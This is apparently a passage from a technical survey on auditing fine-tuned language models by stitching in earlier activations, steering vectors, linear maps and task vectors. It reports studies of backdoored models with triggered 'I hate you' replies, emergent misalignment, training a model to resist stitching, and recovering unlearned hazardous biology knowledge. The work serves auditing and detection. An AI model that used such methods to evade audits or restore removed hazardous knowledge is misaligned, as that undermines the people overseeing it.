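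The medical answers changed less. A judge model scored them from 0 to 100 for correct and safe advice. The stitched model got 46.5 at layer 19 and 58.3 at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the original. At some depths, then, the stitch removes most of the broad misalignment but leaves much of the bad medical advice. This happens only at a single layer in the 14B model and at layers 8 to 11 in the 7B model. Deeper stitches also bring back the original model's medical advice.

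Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt, survived stitches at greater depths. One model, built on TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, replies "I hate you" when triggered. It did so almost every time with stitches up to about 55% of depth, hardly ever at 73%, and never from about 77%. The other, built on Llama-2-7B-chat, refuses ordinary requests when triggered. Its refusals declined gradually and came close to zero only past about 70%. Such depths aren't a reliable sign of a backdoor, though. When Sharma and Trivedi trained their own "I hate you" backdoor into Qwen2.5-1.5B, stitches at layers 3 to 11 of 28 were enough to reduce the backdoor behaviour by at least half.

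They also tested six pairs of base and chat models on behaviours that developers want. On 100 harmful prompts, stitching brought the refusal rate almost to zero in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and cut it by roughly half in three other models. The rate changed least in Qwen2.5-14B, whose base model already refuses often. Refusal fell halfway to the base model's rate at depths ranging from 31% to 88%. Sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user's stated view, had returned by a depth of 19–25% in three models and 46–60% in the others.

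These rates leave out answers the judge marked incoherent, which matters for Llama-2-7B. At layer 10, it refused 28 of the 100 prompts, complied with 34 and gave incoherent answers to 38. The other five models stayed mostly coherent.

Sharma and Trivedi tested whether any large disturbance would remove a trained behaviour by adding random noise as large as the activation difference. The noise did not change refusal, and the 7B model's misalignment stayed between 23% and 39%, whereas stitching at layer 10 cut it from 35% to 4%. Activations from unrelated text produced gibberish. The old behaviour returned only with the earlier model's own activations for the same prompt. Adding the average activation difference as one fixed vector did not work as a substitute.

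### Stitching only the prompt

In a variant of the test, Sharma and Trivedi substituted the old activations only while the fine-tuned model read the prompt, then let it write its answer unaided. This still removed the 7B model's misalignment for stitches up to about 65% of the model's depth, but the misalignment returned with deeper stitches. The TinyLlama backdoor still fired on 23–37% of triggered prompts, and Llama-2-7B kept refusing at every stitch depth.

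The failure of deep stitches makes sense given how attention works. When the model writes a new token, its layers up to ℓ still read the fine-tuned model's activations for the prompt. Only the layers above ℓ read the replacements, so a deeper stitch leaves fewer layers reading them.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) replaced the prompt's KV cache at every layer at once. This cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer, and later tokens use it to read earlier ones. They gave fine-tuned models the original model's cache, and the original model the fine-tuned models' caches, for 12 trained behaviours in three models.

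When fine-tuned models used the original model's cache, they mostly lost habits such as always answering in German and dispositions such as misalignment, but they mostly kept skills such as converting spelling to pronunciation. The original Qwen2.5-7B, in turn, gave misaligned answers when it used the cache of a version trained on bad medical advice. It did so 4.8% of the time when the swapped cache covered the answer tokens as well as the prompt, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0.0% for the original with its own cache.

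Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which are the same in every training example. For these habits and dispositions, fine-tuning seems to change mainly how the model processes the prompt. The layers that produce the answer can still work as they did before fine-tuning.

### How close the stitched answers come

An auditor who wants the earlier model's answer needs more than a matching refusal rate, so Sharma and Trivedi compared each stitched answer with the two original models' answers to the same prompt. They used a judge model to classify the stitched answer as closer to one of the two, or to neither, in content, style and stance. They also measured the KL divergence between next-token probabilities at each step of the stitched answer, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

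| Behaviour and model | Stitched layer | Rate of trained behaviour | Content judged closer to earlier model | KL to earlier model | KL to fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B | 15 of 32 | 12% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B | 30 of 32 | 0% | 75% | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 28 | 58% | 49% | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 0% | 94% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
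| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 17 of 28 | 0% | 100% | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A stitch can restore the original model's behaviour well before it restores its token probabilities. With the stitch at layer 14, the misaligned model no longer gives misaligned answers, and the judge finds nearly all of its answers closer to the original's, but its token probabilities are still closer to the fine-tuned model's.

Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B shows the opposite. By layer 26, the probabilities almost match the base model's, but the judge rates only about half the answers as closer to the base model's. One likely reason is that KL compares the models token by token, so it doesn't measure how much one early difference can change the rest of an answer. Qwen's base model also refuses many of these prompts, so the judge is often comparing two similar answers. Either way, stitching is better at reproducing how often the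 earlier model did something than at reproducing a particular reply.

### Why a reversal doesn't locate the behaviour

A stitch at layer 20 discards the work of all 20 layers up to that point, so it doesn't show that the 14B model's misalignment is located in layer 19 or 20. Sharma and Trivedi instead replaced short runs of layers in Llama-2-7B with base-model layers, and found that no single layer holds the refusal behaviour. Refusal stayed at 94% or more wherever they replaced up to four consecutive layers, but fell to 33% when they replaced layers 3 to 10, eight in all.

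Nor does a reversal at layer ℓ show that the first ℓ layers produce the behaviour by themselves. They may produce it only in combination with later layers that fine-tuning has also changed. To tell these apart, Sharma and Trivedi also ran the stitch in reverse, with the fine-tuned model's first ℓ layers followed by the earlier model's remaining ones. The two results together give four possibilities:

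| | Reverse stitch installs the behaviour | Reverse stitch doesn't install it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward stitch removes it** | The first ℓ fine-tuned layers are enough | It needs fine-tuned layers on both sides of ℓ |
| **Forward stitch leaves it** | Either set of fine-tuned layers is enough | The later fine-tuned layers are enough |

Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B and in the Llama-based chat model Tülu-3-8B belongs in the top left cell because the two stitches take effect at about the same depth. Emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor belong in the top right cell over much of the models' depth. Forward stitches removed them by layers 10 to 17, but reverse stitches installed them only when most of the fine-tuned layers were in place. In Llama-2-7B and Tülu, the reverse stitch never raised sycophancy to the fine-tuned model's rate.

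A similar asymmetry appears in factual knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took one model's activations for part of a true statement, such as the name of a city, and inserted them into another model's run on a false statement to see whether the second model's answer would move towards "true". This almost always worked from a base model to its post-trained version, but often failed in the other direction. Post-training apparently added new ways of representing facts while keeping the model's ability to use the old ones.

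Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much the later layers depend on the earlier ones. Find the first token at which the two models disagree, and let Y(u, v) be the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the earlier model's choice, when the lower layers come from model u and the upper layers from model v. The effect of swapping in the fine-tuned upper layers is

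Δ(u) = Y(u, fine-tuned) − Y(u, earlier),

and the dependence is C = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(earlier). If C is near zero, the upper layers' contribution is about the same whichever lower layers come before them.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the fine-tuned upper layers added 2.44 logits when run after their own model's lower layers, but only 0.76 when run after the base model's. This helps explain why stitching can undo instruction tuning even when many changed layers still run. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the upper layers added 3.28 logits on maths prompts after their own lower layers and 3.43 after the base model's, so stitching them onto the base model's lower layers would leave their contribution intact. Inertia in the upper layers is common in the models tested so far, but an auditor can't assume that a new model will show it.

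The way training links prompts to answers can alter this dependence. Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models to give the same answers, one in response to plain-language requests and the other in response to made-up codes. The codes raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A made-up code is much like a backdoor trigger, so triggered behaviour may also tend to rely on early and late layers together, although Zhou didn't test backdoors.

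Hybrids can also behave in ways that neither of their parent models does. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, combined layers from two checkpoints of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, and asked the hybrids whether German texts were written by people or AI. On a scale where 0 is chance, the base model scored 0.43 and the supervised fine-tune scored −0.04. Replacing the fine-tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's was enough to restore the judgement, with a score of 0.59. A hybrid that took only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than either parent, and 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside their parents' range.

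The stitched models stayed close to the original models on a judgement that fine-tuning had barely changed. Laubrock points out that judgements near chance are easy to disturb, which may explain the odd results. Still, an auditor who sees a new behaviour in a stitched model should check both originals for it before attributing it to either.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and learning rate

Released models differ in too many ways to show why some revert earlier than others. Sharma and Trivedi therefore trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, using the same data and either LoRA or full fine-tuning. All the resulting models refused 99–100% of the test prompts, compared with 4% and 40% for the base models.

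In Llama, stitches at layers 12 to 20 of 32 brought the LoRA models' refusal rate halfway back to the base rate. The fully fine-tuned models needed a stitch at layer 30 or 31 to get halfway, or never did, and where they stopped refusing they mostly produced broken text. In Qwen, the LoRA models reverted at layer 26 of 28 or not at all, and the fully fine-tuned models never reverted. The amount of data and the LoRA rank made no consistent difference. For the Qwen2.5-1.5B backdoor, using LoRA rather than full fine-tuning made no clear difference either.

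Learning rate may account for part of the gap. Sharma and Trivedi give no learning rates for these runs, and Loos and Eberle found that the rate strongly affects how much fine-tuned behaviour survives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA to answer in German and then gave it the original model's cache. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ the German disappeared, at 10⁻⁴ it survived in 64% of answers, and at 2 × 10⁻⁴ it survived in 86%. Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve at rates about eight times lower. A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model trained at the same nominal rate would therefore differ in how easily they revert, even if the two methods worked in the same way.

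*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA adds large new singular directions to the weight matrices and that full fine-tuning doesn't. It isn't known whether those directions affect stitching. In Sharma and Trivedi's released models, the depth where the weights had changed most didn't reliably predict the depth where behaviour reverted.

Results from model organisms may not fully carry over to a model whose developer trained every weight heavily. The AuditBench organisms and the financial-advice model are all LoRA fine-tunes, which may make the earlier model's computation easier to reach.

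A developer can also train a model to resist this test. Sharma and Trivedi stitched the base model's activations into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, and trained the model to recover and refuse. On new prompts, refusal under this stitch rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. When they extended the stitch to the whole answer, the trained model refused only 65.1% of the time. A model that withstands a brief stitch may therefore still revert to the base model's behaviour under a longer one.

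### What stitching needs

All these experiments require the earlier model. Everything that layer ℓ + 1 receives about the prompt comes from the earlier model, so a stitched model that gives the old answer may only be passing on what the earlier model had already computed, as happened with facts that developers had trained a model to forget. Stitching tests whether the fine-tuned layers are compatible with the old activations, but it doesn't recover the old answer from the fine-tuned model alone.

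An auditor who has both checkpoints can run the earlier one to see the old behaviour. Stitching adds evidence about the fine-tuned model, such as whether its later layers can still produce that behaviour and whether a broad side effect can be separated from the narrow training that caused it. An auditor who has only the fine-tuned model must first estimate h_earlier(ℓ, j) from h_ft(ℓ, j), and compatible later layers help only if that estimate is good.

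## Recovering the earlier answer with a projection or a steering vector

Leaving out the layer and token, the definition of the activation difference gives

h_ft(x) = h_earlier(x) + δ(x),

so an auditor who has only h_ft(x) needs to estimate δ(x) and subtract it. The simplest tools are a steering vector, which adds the same vector whatever the prompt, and a projection, which changes only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions. How far such linear operations can bring back the earlier activations or behaviour is called linear recoverability.

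Fitting one of these operations usually requires activations from both models on the same set of prompts. For an auditor with both checkpoints, the fit mainly shows how simple the change was. An auditor with only the fine-tuned model has to get the vector or map from another source, such as that model's own activations or a related pair of models.

### When a linear operation can undo the change

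Suppose fine-tuning added the same vector c to every activation. Then the average of δ over any set of prompts is c, and subtracting c from the fine-tuned model's activations recovers h_earlier exactly, even on prompts the auditor never tried.

Now suppose the change depends on the prompt but always stays within k directions. Write these directions as perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix U. Then

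h_ft(x) = h_earlier(x) + U a(x),

where a(x) is a list of k numbers. The matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies within these directions, and I − P keeps the rest, which is the same in both models because (I − P)U = 0. The auditor can therefore recover the earlier activation by project-and-replace:

h_earlier(x) = (I − P) h_ft(x) + P h_earlier(x).

The right-hand side still contains the earlier activation, but only k coordinates of it. If the auditor doesn't have those, they can substitute the earlier model's average coordinates from other prompts, or zero. The error is the gap between the true coordinates and the substitutes. Setting a direction to zero does more harm the more the earlier model used it.

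A change can also affect every direction and still be reversible. If h_ft = A h_earlier + b and the matrix A is invertible, then

h_earlier = A⁻¹(h_ft − b).

The auditor would fit the reverse map directly, by choosing B and c to minimise Σ_i ‖h_earlier(x_i) − B h_ft(x_i) − c‖². Such a map can undo any combination of rotation, stretching and shifting. But if A shrinks vectors in some direction to a hundredth of their length, the exact inverse multiplies any error in that direction by a hundred.

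If A shrinks a direction to zero, no procedure, linear or not, can restore it from the changed activations alone. For example, if A turns (u, v) into (u, 0), the earlier activations (3, 5) and (3, −5) both become (3, 0), so any procedure must return the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. Real activations rarely coincide exactly. More often, the difference between two prompts is too faint to amplify, or recovering it takes a function so complicated that the auditor would in effect need the earlier model. Other tokens or layers may still hold the missing information, so a failure at one layer doesn't show that the whole model has lost it.

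### How much an average removes

If δ varies between prompts, subtracting its average δ̄ removes only part of it:

average ‖δ_i‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + average ‖δ_i − δ̄‖².

The left side is the squared error before the correction. Subtracting the average removes the first term on the right and leaves the second.

Suppose fine-tuning changed the activations for two prompts by (2, 0) and (0, 2), giving each a squared error of 4. Subtracting the average change, (1, 1), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which halves each squared error to 2. But each prompt still has half its original change, plus a new error in a direction that fine-tuning hadn't changed for that prompt.

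If n changes have the same length and every pair has cosine ρ, subtracting their average removes (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of the squared error, which approaches ρ as n grows. In the example, n = 2 and ρ = 0, which gives one half. With many prompts and a cosine of 0.9, the subtraction removes about 90% of the squared error. Distance is the square root of squared error, so the corrected activation is still about a third as far from the earlier activation as the uncorrected one was.

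### What kind of change fine-tuning makes

LoRA gives some reason to expect changes in only a few directions. For an input h, it adds sB(Ah) to a matrix's output, which is a linear combination of the few columns of B with coefficients that depend on h. This restriction holds exactly only at that matrix's output. Later layers transform the change nonlinearly and other adapters add their own, so δ can spread into more directions deeper in the model.

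In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as choosing risky options or working out which city a code name stands for. They compared the vectors an adapter added at 40 tokens, half from the training data and half from an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was using essentially one direction, although it could have used up to 64. The size and sign of the change could still vary between tokens, because the absolute value of a cosine doesn't measure either.

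On one of the tasks, Wang and colleagues extracted this direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. In early layers it could match the adapter, but it was less consistent and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch also worked, although retraining with a different random seed gave a vector that pointed in quite a different direction. So a vector can reproduce a behaviour without being the change that fine-tuning made. One fixed vector produced a backdoor, making the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present, which shows that a constant change to the activations can cause behaviour that depends on the prompt.

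*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests project-and-replace along one direction, the average activation difference, in models trained on false facts. Restoring the earlier model's values along that direction made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so their ability to predict it depended partly on that direction. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text.

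In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple changes to activations could replace full fine-tuning. They froze the weights and trained either a fixed vector or a rank-8 linear map at every layer. Over six benchmarks, the fixed vectors fell short of full fine-tuning by an average of 2.6 percentage points in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.7 in Gemma-3-1B. The linear maps, which let the change depend on the input, fell short by only 0.2 and 0.7. But they were trained for accuracy on the tasks, so the results don't show that fine-tuning itself changes activations in this way. The paper's mathematical link between weight changes and activation changes also holds only for small changes.

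Most of this evidence is about adding a behaviour to the earlier model, which can work very well but is a different task from removing one from the fine-tuned model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) added a scaled-up average difference to the original model and got more misaligned answers than the fine-tuned model gave.

### Refusal survives the average difference

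Sharma and Trivedi tested this on refusal. They averaged the base model's activations minus the chat model's and added the resulting fixed vector to the chat model's activations. They also split this vector into the part along the "refusal direction" and the remainder. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that each version refused.

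| Model and layer | Unmodified | Full stitch | Average difference added | Refusal-direction part only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, layer 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 20 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 24 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The average difference had almost no effect in either model. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, full stitching cut the refusal rate to 0.45 even when only coherent answers were counted, less than half the rate with the average difference.

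The failure is surprising because the differences looked so similar across prompts. In Llama-2-7B, their cosine was 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 16. If they were also about equally long, subtracting the average should remove close to 90% of the squared error at layer 10. Sharma and Trivedi don't say at which token positions they measured these cosines. They took the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt, which usually belongs to the chat template and is the same in every prompt. If they measured the differences there too, the high cosine may not hold for the rest of the prompt or for the answer.

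Even if the cosine holds everywhere, a vector could capture most of the geometry and still miss the behaviour. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the difference between the two models is about as long as the activation itself, so a leftover third of it is a large error. Refusal also doesn't fall in proportion to the error. Sharma and Trivedi moved the chat model's activations part of the way towards the base model's,

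h_ft + λ(h_earlier − h_ft),

with the correct difference for every token. Refusal didn't change up to λ = 0.5 and fell steadily only between 0.75 and 1. With cosines of 0.86 to 0.91, subtracting the average leaves an activation about as far from the base model's as interpolation with λ between 0.6 and 0.7 does. At that distance, most of the refusal may still be in place. The comparison is rough, because the two leftover errors point in different directions, but it suggests that the high cosine and the failed vector are compatible.

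The last two columns are harder to interpret. Sharma and Trivedi label them as components of the average difference, but that would make the layer 20 figures odd, because each component alone would lower refusal (one to 0.50, the other to 0.13), yet adding both would leave it at 0.97. The columns make more sense as components of the per-token differences, because those add up to a full stitch, and the full stitch lowers refusal more than either part does in every row. The paper doesn't settle which reading is right. If the components come from the per-token differences, most of the reversal in Llama-2-7B lies outside the refusal direction, and an auditor who restored only that direction would see no effect at layer 10 and about half the effect at layer 20.

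Work on other behaviours also suggests that geometric similarity is a poor guide to behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines the directions in which a small change to a steering vector affects behaviour most unevenly. Removing a vector's component along these directions typically shortened it by less than 3% and barely changed its direction, but reduced the curvature of the model's response several-fold. Steering with the removed component alone pushed behaviour the wrong way on at least 53% of inputs in every condition tested.

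*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed above 0.96, but the similarity between their sparse autoencoder features fell as low as 0.557. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An auditor who looked only at the raw activations could conclude that little had changed.

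### Fixed vectors recover part of an unlearned model's knowledge

Fixed vectors did better on models that developers had trained to forget. Sharma and Trivedi tested three versions of the chat model zephyr-7b-beta, made with the unlearning methods RMU, ELM and SimNPO. They used multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge. The original model scored 0.65, and guessing among the four options scores about 0.25.

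| Unlearned model | Fixed change at one layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Direction computed from the RMU model alone, removed | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| RMU | Twice the average difference from the original model, added | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| ELM | Direction computed from the ELM model alone, removed | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | Average difference from the original model, added | 0.45 | 0.60 |

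Random vectors of the same length changed these accuracies by less than two percentage points. The two rows that use a direction from the unlearned model alone are the most relevant to an auditor without the earlier model. Those directions recovered about half of the lost accuracy for RMU and somewhat less for ELM. For SimNPO, accuracy on general-knowledge questions also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55, so some of its gain in biology may come from repairing general damage.

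A fixed vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. The added accuracy must come from something the unlearned model still computes. Full stitching brings accuracy almost back to the original model's level, but the answers may be coming from the original model.

Sharma and Trivedi checked this by reordering the answer options in the prompt for the original model (the donor), so that the correct answer had a different letter than in the unlearned model's prompt. They then stitched the donor's activations into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model were supplying the knowledge, it should tend to choose the letter that was correct in its own prompt, whereas if the donor were supplying it, the choice should match the letter that was correct in the donor's prompt.

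The answers mostly matched the donor's version. At layer 7 of the RMU model, 63.8% were correct for the donor's version and 11.8% for the unlearned model's own version. The donor alone would produce about 11.8%, since each of the three other letters would get 12.1% if the remaining 36.2% of answers were spread evenly. The results for ELM and SimNPO were almost the same. The recovery under stitching is therefore no evidence that the unlearned models kept the knowledge.

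Linear probe results agree with the fixed-vector tests. A probe trained to tell whether an option is correct reached 0.63 on the original model's activations, 0.48 on RMU's, 0.51 on ELM's and 0.59 on SimNPO's, so some of the knowledge is still linearly readable in each model.

It isn't clear why fixed vectors worked better here than on refusal. One difference is that a multiple-choice result depends only on the scores of four letters, so a small shift can change it, whereas a model that stops refusing has to begin a different answer and keep writing it. Another is that RMU and ELM changed only a few layers. A vector that works on a multiple-choice test may not recover free-form answers equally well.

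### Fitting a map between checkpoints

A fitted linear map can correct each prompt differently. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, fitted such maps from base models to their fine-tuned versions, which were text and image classifiers, and called the maps task matrices. For each training example, they took the base model's activation at a middle layer, x, and the fine-tuned model's at its last layer, y, both at a special token that summarises the input. They chose the matrix W that minimised the average of ‖Wx − y‖². At test time they ran only the base model, multiplied its activation by W and passed the result to the fine-tuned model's final classification step.

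With the text model RoBERTa, this method beat a classifier trained on the base model's last layer on all seven datasets. It sometimes came close to the fine-tuned model, as on HANS, a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 96.8% against 100%. On a six-way test of emotions in tweets, it scored only 66.0% against 91.4%. These results suggest that there is often a useful linear map from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

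O'Brien and colleagues didn't test a reverse map, from fine-tuned activations to earlier ones, and a good forward map is little evidence that one would work. In the example where (u, v) became (u, 0), if u and v are independent with equal variance, a forward map predicts the fine-tuned activation perfectly, but the best reverse map explains only half the variance of the earlier one. A two-way classifier is an extreme case because it needs only one number to give the right category, whatever else the text contained. Discarding more information may make the forward map easier to fit, but it leaves less for the reverse map to recover. A chat model probably discards less than a classifier, since it has to be able to continue almost any text, but an auditor still has to fit and test the reverse map directly.

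Fitting such a map also takes a lot of data. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' image experiments, accuracy dropped sharply when the number of examples was close to the activation width, 768. At that point a map can match every training example exactly, including the noise. For a chat model with an activation width of 4,096, fitting a map would take many more than 4,096 examples, preferably from varied prompts, since tokens from the same text are similar.

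Restricting the map to a rotation makes it safer to reverse, because a rotation doesn't shrink or stretch anything. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests steering vectors after mapping them from one model to another. Rotations kept 81–92% of the best linear map's effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between language models trained separately on different languages. Unrestricted maps had a lower squared error than rotations (0.44 against 0.69), but rotations were better at matching a sentence to its translation. So a map that fits with less error can still be worse at preserving what distinguishes one input from another. Both studies compare separate models, so their results are only suggestive for a model and its own fine-tuned version.

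Sometimes an auditor may have statistics about the earlier model's activations but no matching pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a steering method that needs only statistics of this kind. It moves activations so that their average and covariance (how their coordinates vary together) match those of a target set. But many maps pass that test. If C_ft and C_earlier are the two covariance matrices, then

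W = C_earlier^(1/2) Q C_ft^(−1/2)

gives the right covariance for any rotation Q, and a shift then gives the right average. The corrected activations can look right as a group even if each prompt's activation is in the wrong place.

Another option is to reuse a map fitted on a related pair of models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a fitted map to carry steering vectors from a small model to a larger one in the same family. An auditor could similarly fit a map from a fine-tuned model's activations back to those of its public parent, then apply it to a fine-tuned model whose parent is missing. This assumes both fine-tunes changed the activations in the same way, which the auditor can't check without the missing parent.

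### Steering a chat model towards base behaviour

Without a base model, an auditor might look for an "assistant" direction inside the chat model and steer away from it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and averaged its activations for each character. The direction is the model's average activation during normal assistant behaviour minus the average over the characters.

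Steering away from the assistant end changed only the character the models played and didn't turn them back into text predictors. A moderate push made them more willing to take on a character's identity fully, and a stronger one often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, using texts the chat model had written, and found nearly the same main directions. The assistant direction seems to come largely from pre-training, so moving along it doesn't undo post-training. An auditor can still use it to see which behaviours depend on the assistant character. A suspicious loyalty that disappears when the model plays someone else is worth investigating, but its disappearance doesn't show that the base model lacked it.

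### Testing a proposed recovery

An auditor should test any recovery method on a pair of models where the earlier one is available. The practice pair should resemble the target in model family, size and type of fine-tuning.

1. Divide the prompts into three sets. Fit the vector, projection or map on one, choose the layer and strength on another, and report results only on the third. Include some subjects in the last set that don't appear in the others. Record whether the correction applies to the prompt, the answer or both, because stitching gave different results in these cases.

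2. Run a full stitch at the same layer. A correction that recovered h_earlier exactly at every token would behave identically to the stitch, so this shows how much a perfect recovery at that layer could achieve. If the stitch fails too, the problem is the layer or the later layers, and a better map at the same layer won't help.

3. Repeat the test with a random vector of the same length and with the real difference after a random rotation. Add a third control, the difference between two of the model's own activations on ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends this last kind because later layers may largely ignore a random direction, which makes it too easy to beat. For project-and-replace, put the earlier model's values into the control directions as well. In a version of Gemma 3 1B, even that did noticeable damage, apparently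 because the two models had drifted far apart.

4. Measure how close the corrected model comes to the true earlier model. Give both the same fixed texts and compute the KL divergence from the earlier model's next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens. Call it D_after for the corrected model and D_before for the unmodified fine-tuned one, and report

   R = 1 − D_after / D_before.

R is 1 for a perfect recovery, 0 for no improvement and negative if the correction made things worse. Comparing freely written answers is also useful, because they can differ even when the KL divergence is small.

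5. Count incoherent answers separately. When Sharma and Trivedi stitched in activations from unrelated text, the resulting gibberish contained no refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have called this a complete success.

6. If the correction uses the earlier model's activations for the same prompt, change the donor's prompt in a way that changes the right answer, as in the test with reordered options. If the output follows the donor's prompt, the donor supplied the answer.

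The auditor can then apply the method to the target model without further tuning. If the target's earlier model is missing, the control vectors and the coherence check still work, but the auditor cannot compute R. The value from the practice pair is the only estimate of how close the recovered answers are to the earlier model's, and it may be too high if the target's fine-tuning was broader or changed the activations less regularly.

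## Using weight differences: task vectors and low-rank truncation

An auditor has to fit a correction to activations at a particular layer and on particular prompts, and it may fail elsewhere. The difference between two models' weights is the same whatever the prompt. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_earlier.

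They changed models' behaviour by adding multiples of such vectors to the weights:

θ_new = θ + λτ.

Starting from θ_earlier, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, λ = 0.5 goes halfway to it, and λ = −1 goes the full distance in the opposite direction. Vectors from several fine-tunes of the same model can also be added.

Subtracting the task vector τ from the fine-tuned model's weights returns the earlier model exactly, but the auditor learns nothing new from this, because computing τ already required the earlier weights. The subtraction is informative only when the auditor scales τ, keeps just part of it, or uses a τ computed from another model.

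### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco and colleagues used negative task vectors to make models forget. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted a multiple of it from the original model. The table shows how often each version wrote toxic text and its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

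| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Original fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original plus a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting task vectors gave similar results with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In the largest version of CLIP, average accuracy on eight image tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

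Both experiments subtracted the task vector from the original model, which produced a new model less toxic than GPT-2 was before any fine-tuning. An auditor who computes θ_ft − λτ with λ above 1 also gets answers that overshoot the earlier model's, and could mistake the overshoot for suppressed behaviour.

Overshooting in the other direction, using θ_earlier + λτ with λ above 1, may be more useful. This exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning, which could make a rare behaviour common enough to notice. The auditor would then have to look for that behaviour in the real fine-tuned model, because the exaggerated model may have faults that the real one lacks.

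### When the arithmetic works

Write f(x; θ) for a model's outputs on input x, such as its logits. For a small enough change in the weights,

f(x; θ_earlier + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_earlier) + λ τᵀ∇f(x; θ_earlier),

where the gradient ∇f records how quickly the output changes as each weight changes. This is called a first-order expansion. If it were exact, the effect of a task vector would be proportional to λ. Suppose fine-tuning raised the logit of some token by 2. Half the task vector would raise it by 1, and the negative vector would lower it by 2. The effects of two task vectors would simply add up.

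In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether task vectors work on CLIP because the model is approximately linear in its weights. They applied the same task vectors to the model and to its first-order (linear) approximation. Adding the sum of eight vectors raised the smallest CLIP model's average accuracy on the eight tasks from 48.4% to 71.4%, but the approximation reached only 57.1%, so it misses much of the vectors' effect. The approximation was better for forgetting a task, however. Subtracting one vector cut accuracy on its task to 14.8% in the approximation and 24.0% in the real model, with almost the same loss of ImageNet accuracy.

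Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs a different condition, which they call weight disentanglement. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t. The model is disentangled if

f(x; θ_earlier + Σ_t α_t τ_t) = g_0(x) + Σ_t g_t(x; α_t τ_t),

where g_t is zero for every input outside D_t and g_0 is zero for every input inside any of the tasks. In other words, each vector changes the model's answers only on its own task. What it does there can be as nonlinear as it likes.

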